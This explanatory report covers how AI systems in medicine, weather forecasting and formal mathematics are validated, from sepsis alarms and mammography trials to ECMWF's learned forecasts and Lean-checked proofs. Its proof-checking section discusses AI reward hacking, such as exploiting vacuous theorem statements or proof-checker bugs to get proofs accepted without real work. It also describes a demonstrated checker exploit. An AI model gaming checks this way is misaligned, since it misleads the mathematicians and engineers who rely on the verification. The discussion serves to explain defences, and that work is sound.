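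Neither evaluation measured whether the new model saves lives. Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results and three years after its replacement came out. The FDA had never approved the original, so it had no approval to withdraw, and each hospital had to decide when to stop using it.

### The MASAI trial

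Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every eighteen months to two years. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, but radiologists are scarce. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether an AI system called Transpara could reduce their work without missing more cancers. Transpara is a neural network that its makers trained and tested on more than 200,000 examinations.

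Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups after staff had taken their scans. In one group, two radiologists read each scan as usual. In the other, Transpara first scored each scan from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each score. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. Transpara also marked suspicious spots on scans scoring 8 or more. Radiologists read these scans unaided before looking at the marks. They had instructions to call back women whose scans scored in the top 1 per cent, unless the alarm was obviously false.

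The researchers had planned a safety check after 80,000 women (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*). Screening in the AI group had to find more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women. It found 6.1, so the trial continued. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gives the full screening results, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the cancers found later.

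| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers, with almost the same rate of false alarms. But some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, and a system could raise its count by finding more of those. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which appear between a clear scan and the next one and tend to be more aggressive.

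The AI group had 12 per cent fewer interval cancers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, and the result falls just inside that limit. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the women in the trial, but the statistics can't establish that it holds for others.

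Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer were found afterwards. Many of the other 65 might have been found at the next screening, in which case finding them early could help, but some might never have caused harm. Reassuringly, Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, and that the lowest-grade early growths did not increase. Following the women through later screenings would give a better answer, because the AI group should then have fewer cancers left to find.

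MASAI was also too small and too short to show whether AI-supported reading prevents deaths. It cannot separate the effect of sorting the scans from the effect of marking suspicious spots. It did not test AI reading alone, since at least one radiologist looked at every scan. All the readings were done at one Swedish unit, mostly by experienced radiologists, and the trial used one make of scanner and one version of the software. Results from elsewhere are consistent with MASAI's, but *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises against averaging them with MASAI because the studies asked different questions. A Korean study, for instance, added AI to a single radiologist's reading and raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000.

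### Why a low-risk prediction could kill

A randomised trial compares what happens to patients when doctors use a system with what happens when they don't. A test on past records cannot do this, and an older pneumonia model shows how dangerous the difference can be. In the 1990s American researchers trained several models on the records of about 14,000 pneumonia patients to predict who would die, aiming to help doctors decide whom to admit and whom to treat at home. Rich Caruana, who trained the neural network, later described the project with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The network was the most accurate model, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression.

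Another program, trained on the same records, generated readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate was lower than that of other patients.

Suppose hospitals send asthma patients with pneumonia to intensive care, where 5 per cent die, but 12 per cent would die if they were treated at home. Of the other pneumonia patients, 10 per cent die under ordinary care. A model trained on these hospitals' records would correctly predict a 5 per cent risk of death for asthma patients. A doctor who took this as a reason to send them home would more than double their risk. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would only confirm that it was accurate,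 because the asthma patients in those records would also have received intensive care.

The team decided against using the neural network on patients. They could have corrected the asthma problem, but they could not tell what similar patterns the network had learned. The 2015 paper used the same data to build a model that draws a separate risk curve for each factor, which doctors can inspect and edit. The model was about as accurate as the best black boxes the researchers compared it with. It also predicted lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too had received faster or more intensive care.

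### London and Rudin on accuracy and explanation

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that medicine should first ask whether a system's accuracy has been validated. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he argues that medicine's causal theories are often incomplete or wrong. He cites drugs that doctors used without knowing why they worked, such as aspirin and lithium, and treatments that made sense in theory but proved useless or harmful. London would restrict each AI system to the specific task it has been validated for. The pneumonia network would fail that requirement, because nobody had tested it for deciding whom to send home.

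Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants models for high-stakes decisions to be interpretable from the start. Her paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) disputes the usual assumption that interpretable models are less accurate. She finds that simple models often do as well as complex ones on data with meaningful columns, such as age or blood pressure. Her best-known example is a short list of rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that predicted rearrest in Florida about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score used in American courts. She also cites a neural network for chest X-rays that used the word "portable" printed on some images, which identified the type of machine and had nothing to do with the lungs.

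Epic's original model is a difficult case for both Rudin and London. Anyone who read its formula and saw antibiotic orders among the inputs had a reason to suspect the problem, which supports Rudin. But administrators at many hospitals could read the formula, and only a test on patients showed how badly the alarm performed, which supports London. (Rudin would call the model a black box anyway, because it was proprietary.) The MASAI trial supports London more directly, because nobody can fully explain why Transpara gives a scan a risk score of 10, yet the evidence for using it is much stronger than for the sepsis alarm.

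Interpretability is also hardest to achieve with images. Jon Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2024) simplified a neural network that estimates a woman's future risk of breast cancer, so that its score depends on differences between her left and right breasts that a radiologist can locate. *AsymMirai* reports an AUROC of 0.79 for the simplified network in predicting cancer within a year, compared with 0.84 for the original. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on what doctors gain from being able to check the score.

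*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Joshua Hatherley, Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard, 2024), a reply to London and others, argues that patients benefit from a system only if clinicians use it well, so a less accurate model that clinicians understand may produce better results. This is plausible, but experiments give it limited support. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) showed 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure, some with predictions from a deliberately biased AI. The biased predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and by 9.1 when heat maps showed which parts of the X-ray the AI had relied on. Heat maps are the kind of after-the-fact explanation Rudin opposes, but *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2021) tested simple models whose workings people could see. Members of the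 public who saw how a model estimated apartment prices were worse at spotting its large mistakes than those who saw only its estimates, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

Rudin's advice seems sound for tables of patient data, since a readable model gives up little accuracy and may expose an error like the asthma rule before anyone gets hurt. The model would still need London's test, because a doctor reading it is most likely to catch errors that look absurd and could easily miss less surprising ones.

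### Updating a model after approval

A trial such as MASAI tests one version of a program, and makers change their software often. In the United States, a company that significantly changes a medical device normally has to apply to the FDA again. A predetermined change control plan lets the agency approve certain future changes when it reviews the original application. The FDA issued guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and another version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled*, in August 2025.

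Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan for AI-enabled device software* describes the three parts of a plan. The company lists the changes it expects to make, sets out how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their likely benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a mammogram reader might plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner. It would state in advance which images it will test the new version on and how many cancers that version must find. The company can release the new version without another application if it passes. The approval does not cover a version that fails or a change outside the plan.

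This works like a staged rollout in which the regulator agrees to the rule for each step in advance. It is only as good as the tests in the plan. A test on stored scans can show within days whether a new version still finds known cancers, but it cannot be used to count interval cancers, which took two years in the MASAI trial. A sepsis model that passed a test on stored records could still have the fault that Kamran and colleagues found.

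Under the guidance, companies should also explain how they will monitor a device after an update. Monitoring is necessary even when the software stays the same, because the patients may change. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a surge in alarms from Epic's original model when the pandemic began. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues (2021) report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that Michigan Medicine's own hospital switched its alarms off in April 2020.

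Much of this work falls to hospitals, and many do not do it. In a national survey by Paige Nong and colleagues (2025), 61 per cent of American hospitals that used predictive models said they had checked the models' accuracy on local data. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* notes that nobody has to file a central report when faulty AI causes a patient to miss out on proper care.

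Even careful monitoring can mislead a hospital about an alarm's accuracy, because staff respond to the alarm. Wong and colleagues point out that an alarm may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. Researchers use those orders to help identify sepsis in the records, so the doctor's response can make the alarm look correct. An alarm that leads to early treatment may also prevent sepsis and then be counted as false. Mass General Brigham avoided both problems by hiding the scores during its test. Once an alarm is in use, a hospital could show it for only a random half of patients, as the Cleveland researchers did, but it would have to be willing to withhold warnings for the rest.

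## AI weather forecasts: scored against the weather every day

Weather forecasts are easier to judge than sepsis alarms, because a storm follows the same course whatever anyone predicts, while hospital staff who respond to an alarm change what happens to the patient. Forecasters also learn within days whether they were right. Since February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an organisation of 35 countries, has issued official forecasts from a neural network alongside those from its physics model.

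### Equations and learned weights

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how each part will change. ECMWF's version, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), has grid points about 9 km apart. The model has to start from an estimate of the current weather everywhere, including places without instruments. ECMWF makes this estimate, called an analysis, by combining a recent short forecast with about 60 million observations from satellites, planes, boats, buoys and ground stations.

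The learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), starts from the same analysis but contains no equations of the atmosphere. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes how ECMWF trained it. Most of the data came from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather from old observations and a physics model. The network received the state of the atmosphere at a given time between 1979 and 2022, along with the state six hours before, and predicted the state six hours after. Training adjusted the network's weights to reduce the squared error of these predictions.

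To look further ahead, the network takes its own prediction as the new starting point and repeats the step, 40 times for a ten-day forecast. ECMWF added a second phase of training on chains of up to 12 steps, or three days, so that the network learned to work from its own output. A ten-day forecast takes about two and a half minutes on one graphics chip. ECMWF (2025) estimates that it uses about a thousandth of the energy of a physics-based forecast.

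An AIFS forecast includes winds, pressure and humidity as well as rain, so meteorologists can often give a physical reason why it looks plausible. But they can't say how the model's weights turned today's weather into that forecast, or whether they would work in weather unlike any in the training data. With the IFS, meteorologists can trace a forecast back through the equations.

Without equations, early versions of the network also predicted negative amounts of rain, and sometimes more rain from rising warm air than rain in total. ECMWF added a final layer that makes both errors impossible. The layer also improved the rain forecasts, and most of that improvement disappeared when Moldovan and colleagues retrained the model without the limit on rain.

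### From trial to daily use

ECMWF began running a trial version of the AIFS four times a day in October 2023 and made the forecasts public. The AIFS became an official product with round-the-clock support on 25 February 2025. The IFS kept running beside it, and national weather services chose which to use. An ensemble version followed on 1 July (ECMWF, 2025). It produces 51 slightly different forecasts each time to show the range of weather that might occur. Version 2 of both systems replaced the first on 12 May 2026, after ECMWF ran the old and new versions in parallel so that users could test the change.

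Forecasters use several scores. Root mean square error measures the typical size of the errors, giving extra weight to large ones. Anomaly correlation measures how well a forecast predicts departures from the usual weather for the time of year. The table gives results for the AIFS model that produces a single forecast. The first three rows come from Moldovan and colleagues and cover 2023, a year the network had not trained on. The last row comes from *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues.

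| Forecast | Checked against | AIFS compared with IFS |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale pressure and temperature patterns above the Northern Hemisphere, several days ahead | ECMWF's analysis | 12 to 24 hours better |
| Rain over 24 hours, at all lead times | Weather stations | About a day better |
| More than 10 mm of rain in 24 hours in Europe, one to six days ahead | Weather stations | Worse, with too few heavy falls predicted |
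| Height of ocean waves, several days ahead (version 2) | Satellites | Errors about 10 per cent smaller |

"A day better" means that, for example, a six-day forecast from the AIFS is about as good as a five-day forecast from the IFS.

The poor result for heavy rain comes partly from how the network is trained. Suppose 20 mm of rain will fall on one of two towns, with equal probability. A forecast that picks one town is exactly right half the time. The other half, it is wrong by 20 mm in both towns, so its squared errors total 800, or 400 on average. A forecast of 10 mm for each town always has squared errors totalling 200, half that average, although neither town will ever get 10 mm. A network that minimises squared error therefore learns to smooth out extremes, which is a mild and unintended form of gaming the test.

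ECMWF chose to reduce the smoothing in version 2, even though this made some scores slightly lower than they would otherwise have been. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, consider the sharper forecasts more useful. Scores also don't always reflect physical errors. In version 1, the large-scale rising and sinking of air in the tropics was too strong near the top of the atmosphere. Version 2 corrected this, but Clare and colleagues report that the correction did not directly improve the scores.

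### Rain from a clear sky

A few months of daily use exposed a fault that the trial had not. In certain places, including one in the Fens in eastern England and another in southern Mongolia, the AIFS predicted rain day after day under high pressure and cloudless skies. The predicted rain was usually 1 or 2 mm a day but could reach 25 mm. ECMWF staff called the fault "rain pox".

*Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction* (Pinnington, 2026) gives two causes. An upgrade to the physics system had introduced a fault in the soil moisture values that both models start from. The AIFS had also learned a false connection from soil moisture to rain, when the main effect is that rain wets the soil. The false connection apparently did little harm while the soil values resembled those in the training data.

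ECMWF corrected the soil values in May 2025 and retrained the network, giving soil moisture a hundredth of its previous weight. The corrected version went live on 31 July, according to ECMWF (2025), though the journal article on it gives 27 August. ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues*, a public list of faults, describes the new version's overall skill as equivalent to the old one's, so global averages would have been a poor way to find the fault. But it was obvious on a map to anyone who knew that settled, cloudless air does not produce rain. Meteorologists could use that knowledge to check the output without knowing how the network worked.

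### Disturbing an artificial atmosphere

Good scores can't show whether a network has learned how the atmosphere behaves or only which patterns tend to follow which. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, investigated this with Huawei's network, Pangu-Weather. They started it from long-term average weather, which is smoother than any real day in its training data, and adjusted each step so that the average stayed constant. They then added a disturbance in one place and watched it spread. They expected it to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the training prevented that.

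Instead, the effects spread outwards much as physics predicts, in four different tests:

- When they warmed the air over part of the tropics by 0.1°C a day, the winds nearby formed a pattern that theorists had worked out decades ago. Over 20 days, waves spread into both hemispheres and were larger in the one where it was winter.
- A patch of low pressure high above the western Pacific produced storms with realistic fronts in winter, and much weaker storms in summer.
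- When they lowered the pressure in one area but left the wind unchanged, air first moved towards the low. Within about six hours it had turned to blow around it, as the Earth's rotation requires.
- Small areas of low pressure in the tropical Atlantic grew into hurricanes only if the initial drop was more than about 5 hectopascals (hPa), the unit of air pressure on weather maps. After Hakim and Masanam removed all the moisture from the air, a disturbance that had grown rapidly died away.

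The last test is especially interesting because hurricanes get their energy from condensing water vapour, and Pangu-Weather has no equation for condensation. Hakim and Masanam conclude that the model "encodes realistic physics". Their conclusion is reasonable, but they compared the results with earlier research only in broad terms and did not run the same tests on a physics model. Pangu-Weather had also trained on decades of real hurricanes. The tests show that it can respond sensibly to an unfamiliar starting point, but they don't show that it could produce a storm stronger than any in its training data.

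### The withheld cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by removing strong storms from the training data. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. They used ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015 and FourCastNet, an early learned model that takes relatively little compute to train. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, so they removed every sample in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. This excluded roughly all samples with a cyclone of Category 3 or above, on a scale of 1 to 5.

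This removed a quarter of the data, so they also trained a control version that left out a random quarter but kept all the strong storms. Two more versions each left out strong storms from only one ocean. They trained each version five times from random starting weights, making 25 networks, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
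|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, strong storms kept | About the same |
| All strong tropical storms removed | Central pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong storms removed from the western Pacific only | Partly successful in the western Pacific |
| Strong storms removed from the North Atlantic only | Partly successful in the North Atlantic |

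The pressure in all 20 real storms had fallen below 970 hPa, so the networks that had trained without strong storms typically underestimated their strength by at least about 10 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm that was already strong, these networks wrongly predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds rose by 140 km/h in a day, they predicted a moderate Category 3 storm at most. The output gave no sign that the forecast was unreliable.

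The networks did better if they had trained on strong storms in another ocean. A version of FourCastNet trained without any strong storms from the western Pacific still predicted that all 13 test storms there would intensify, and for 3 of them it did about as well as the network trained on everything. Deep low-pressure storms outside the tropics stayed in every version's training data but did not help. Those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, so wind and pressure are related differently in them.

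This may explain a success that ECMWF cites as evidence that the AIFS understands weather. In January 2025 the model accurately forecast, four days ahead, a kind of snowstorm that the US Gulf Coast gets about once in 100 years. Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan write in *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0* that such events give confidence that the model has learned atmospheric physics. But heavy snow is common elsewhere, so the AIFS had trained on plenty of snowstorms, though not there. The forecast is also a single case that ECMWF chose to present.

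The most worrying result for anyone approving such a model is that the networks trained without strong storms scored about as well as the others on ordinary measures, including global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of Category 5 storms. Cyclones cover only about 0.5 per cent of the grid points in global simulations, so doubling a network's errors there alone would raise its average error by roughly 0.5 per cent.

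A check on physical consistency would not have caught the problem either. In a real cyclone, the pressure difference that pulls air inwards nearly balances the forces that push the circling air outwards. FourCastNet's forecasts did not maintain this balance within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not the model had trained on strong storms. The version that predicted Category 5 storms fairly well was no more physically consistent than the version that failed.

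Sun and colleagues tested only one model and one kind of extreme weather. They expect newer models to have the same weakness because they learn in a similar way, but confirming this would require repeating the experiment with those models.

### Record heat and recent cyclones

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested the same weakness on real records in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They collected every case in 2020 where the temperature or wind at a point on the map broke that point's 1979–2017 record for the month. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Three learned models, including Pangu-Weather, had larger errors on these records than ECMWF's high-resolution physics forecast at almost every lead time, although most of them beat it in ordinary weather. The learned models underestimated both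 the heat and the cold, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken.

Six months later, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) disputed the comparison in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. The models in Zhang's study had been trained to minimise squared error, so their forecasts were close to the average of the possible outcomes, as in the example of the two towns. The physics forecast was one possible outcome, which can be extreme. Wessel and colleagues instead compared whole ensembles on heat records from 2022, using two learned models from Google DeepMind, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen.

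The ensembles were judged by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecast gave and what happened (1 if the record fell, 0 if it didn't). For forecasts made three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24 per cent better than ECMWF's physics ensemble and WeatherGen 21 per cent better. Between 39 and 45 per cent of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2. But a simple statistical correction, of the kind weather services routinely apply, cut the physics ensemble's share to between 9 and 16 per cent. It therefore missed many of the records because of a bias that forecasters know how to reduce, though the corrected version predicted records too often and still had worse Brier scores than the learned models.

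The results also depended on what counted as the true temperature. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's operational analysis, which contained 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 appeared in both. The physics ensemble was better at predicting records three days ahead when judged by ERA5. They also compared the forecasts with readings from 5,778 weather stations, on which neither learned model had directly trained. The learned models were again better, by 7 to 10 per cent at three days and 16 to 19 per cent at three and a half. But about half of the station records were hotter than any forecast in the learned ensembles.

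Zhang's result still looks sound for models that issue a single forecast, but it no longer supports a general claim that physics models predict record heat better. The newer study covers only temperature, and only for one year. Its Brier score treats a record broken by a tenth of a degree the same as one broken by five degrees, so the study leaves open whether learned ensembles fall short on the most extreme records.

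For cyclones, the newest models are better at predicting where a storm will go than how strong it will be. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared ensembles on storms from 2025. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast position better than ECMWF's physics ensemble for about 90 per cent of 41 storms. But it predicted peak winds that were too weak, and the physics ensemble was more accurate. Someone deciding which towns to evacuate might reasonably rely on FGN for the storm's path and the physics ensemble for its winds.

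### What daily checking can and cannot catch

Few unexplained outputs are as easy to check as a weather forecast. Forecasters can check a four-day forecast four days later, against satellite data and readings from thousands of stations. These checks are not fully independent, since one heatwave covers many stations, but a year of them covers most kinds of ordinary weather in most places. A forecast may persuade people to leave the coast, but it doesn't change the hurricane's path, so people's responses don't distort the forecast's score. Forecasters can also compare the AIFS with the IFS before the weather arrives. If the IFS predicts that a storm will strengthen and the AIFS predicts that it will weaken, they have a reason to look more closely, even if they can't yet tell which is right.

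Daily checking helps much less with the rarest events. The world has about five to seven Category 5 cyclones a year. By the rule of three, a model would need to get about 60 in a row right to show that it fails on fewer than 1 in 20, which would take around ten years. ECMWF replaced its single-forecast AIFS twice in the 15 months after launch. It can test each new version on past storms that the network did not train on, but every retraining on newer data leaves fewer of them.

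Models still need retraining, partly because older records become a poorer guide to heat as the climate warms. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS Single 1.1.0*, found that the model's upper-air forecasts improved mainly because it was trained on more data. The withheld-cyclone experiment suggests that learned models may cope with weather that is new to one region but familiar in another, though weather that is new everywhere is a greater risk.

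Learned models still depend on physics models, which produced most of their training data and help to make the analysis from which each forecast starts. A fault in the analysis can therefore cause errors in both kinds of forecast at once, and even an improvement to it can make a learned model's forecasts worse. In May 2026 ECMWF upgraded the IFS with a better treatment of the ocean and sea ice. In tests before the switch, the new analysis increased the old AIFS's errors in near-surface temperature by up to 20 per cent. ECMWF trained AIFS version 2 partly on five months of trial data from the upgraded system, which removed most of the added error. In parts of the Arctic, however, errors measured against the new analysis were still 30 per cent larger than before.

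ECMWF is also developing a network that predicts future observations directly from current ones, without an analysis. Pinnington reported in February 2026 that each new version was more skilful. Because the network would not inherit faults from the physics model's starting conditions, the two forecasts would be more useful as checks on each other. Using them this way would require ECMWF to keep running the physics model even if the network became better on every score. For now, ECMWF is still improving the IFS and plans the next upgrade for the second quarter of 2027 (ECMWF 2026).

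## AI-written proofs that a computer checks

A computer can check a mathematical proof completely before anyone relies on it, and the theorem then holds for every case it covers. Forecasters, by contrast, can check a forecast only after the weather arrives, and even years of checks reveal little about the rarest storms. In the autumn of 2026, computer checking allowed mathematicians to accept several AI-written proofs before anyone understood them.

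### How a proof checker works

A proof checker is a program that tests whether a proof is valid. OpenAI and Anthropic both use one called Lean. Leonardo de Moura began it in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving software correct, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

The author writes both the statement and the proof in Lean's formal language, in which every term has an exact definition. Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number is even if it is twice some whole number, so the formal statement amounts to this:

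If a = 2k and b = 2m for some whole numbers k and m, then a + b = 2j for some whole number j.

The proof has to supply j. The author chooses j = k + m, then shows that 2k + 2m = 2(k + m) by citing the rule that multiplication distributes over addition, which Lean's library derives from the definitions of adding and multiplying. A small program called the kernel checks that k + m is a whole number and that the cited rule gives this equation. If the author had chosen j = k × m, the kernel would have rejected the proof.

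The kernel checks only the proof, so the result doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote it. The kernel can check a proof even if nobody understands the argument or can explain how the AI found it.

Checking these proofs requires a large enough computer. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, describes trying to check it. His own machine ran out of memory, and he succeeded only after Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

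### True because its conditions are impossible

Lean can establish that a statement has a valid proof, but people have to decide whether the statement says what they meant. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a medicine pump sounds an alarm whenever the dose d is between 10 and 20 units, but swaps the two numbers:

If d > 20 and d < 10, then the pump sounds its alarm.

The proof is very short. The conditions give 20 < d and d < 10, so 20 < 10, which is false. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that the pump sounds its alarm. The kernel would rightly accept this proof, because no dose meets the conditions and so none can break the rule. But the theorem is useless because it applies to no dose, and the same argument would also prove that the pump stays silent. Logicians call such a theorem vacuously true.

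The engineer could catch the mistake by looking for one dose that meets the conditions, because 15 meets the intended conditions but no dose meets the swapped ones. This test is easy for a one-line statement but much harder when the conditions depend on thousands of lines of definitions.

Some misstatements are easier to catch. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but allows zeros, because Lean counts 0 among the natural numbers. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, this version is false, and anyone who tried to prove it would get stuck. With a vacuous statement, the prover doesn't get stuck, because the proof is easier than the one the author wanted. If developers trained an AI only to get proofs accepted, they could end up rewarding it for exploiting such flaws.

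Reading the statement can take a lot of work. Another company, Axiom, has an AI-written formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem's formal statement means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions.

Sometimes the formal statement is a different theorem from the paper's. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that for around 38 of 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. In one of these papers, on a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, the code proves only a corollary. The checks are still worth having. Three papers from the release were retracted because of a sign error, and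 none of them had Lean code.

### Axioms and faulty checkers

Every proof starts from axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. Lean has three standard ones, and an author can add more. An author can also write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Lean treats the "sorry" as an extra axiom. A single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, so a reader can quickly find any added axiom or "sorry".

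*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, shows why that list matters. The firm's researchers found a function for cutting up text whose compiled version, which runs faster, disagreed with its logical definition in Lean. For a slice taken from an extremely distant position, the definition gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the entire text. Together these results implied that an empty text was not empty, and from that contradiction the researchers "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's editor displayed the tick marks of a finished proof, but the list of axioms included an extra one that allowed the proof to rely on compiled code. Lean's developers fixed the fault completely within five days.

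The kernel can have bugs too. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding these bugs in 2026, and that for a short time researchers found a cluster of them in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen an AI do this unless asked to. The usual defence is to run the same proof through several independently written checkers, because they are unlikely to share a bug. There are now 36 such checkers. Breitner also wrote a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof of its correctness.

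The Lean reference manual treats an AI-written proof that nobody has reviewed as potentially malicious, and recommends the strictest of these checks:

| Check | What it catches | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tick marks in the editor | Gaps in the proof of this theorem | Gaps in another theorem it relies on, or added axioms |
| List of axioms | Those gaps and additions | Code that slips in a theorem without sending it to the kernel |
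| Replaying the stored proof through the kernel | Most unchecked theorems | Code that changes the meaning of the statement |
| Comparison with a trusted copy of the statement, using several checkers | Deliberate tricks, and bugs in any one checker | A trusted copy that states the wrong theorem, or a bug common to all the checkers |

Even with the strictest check, a person must write or read the trusted copy of the theorem's statement. This is far less work than reading the proof, provided the statement's definitions are already in a library that experts have examined.

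### The four-colour theorem

In 1976, mathematicians had to decide whether to accept a proof that no human could check by hand. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, showed that every map must contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions. They then used a computer to show that none of these could appear in a smallest map that needed a fifth colour, so no such map exists.

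The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that nobody could survey the whole argument, so belief in the theorem, like belief in a physical law, rested partly on experiment, in this case one run on a computer. Heidari and Mohseni write that mathematicians argued over whether Appel and Haken had proved the theorem or merely shown it to be true. Most came to accept the proof, partly because people had designed its overall strategy and could understand both the strategy and the program.

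In 2005 Georges Gonthier, a researcher at Microsoft, completed a formal proof of the theorem in Coq, another proof checker, covering both the computer calculation and the reasoning around it. Readers now had to trust only a general checker that had also been used on many other proofs, rather than a program written for this one theorem. That dealt with the worry about a hidden bug, but the cases were no easier to survey, so the part of Tymoczko's objection about understanding remained.

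### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long a computer needs to solve 3-SAT. In 3-SAT, the computer is given a list of conditions, each involving three on-off switches, and must decide whether any setting of the switches meets them all. Trying every setting of n switches takes 2ⁿ attempts. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that no method can do fundamentally better, meaning that every algorithm takes at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero.

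The new algorithms take about 2^(n × log log n / √log n) steps, leaving out constant factors. The fraction multiplying n takes the place of c and shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c can work and the hypothesis is false. The fraction shrinks very slowly, though. Using logarithms to base 2, it is 0.75 when n is 2⁶⁴ and still 0.31 when n is 2¹⁰²⁴. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of this type would beat the older ones below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The new algorithms therefore don't help anyone solve practical problems faster.

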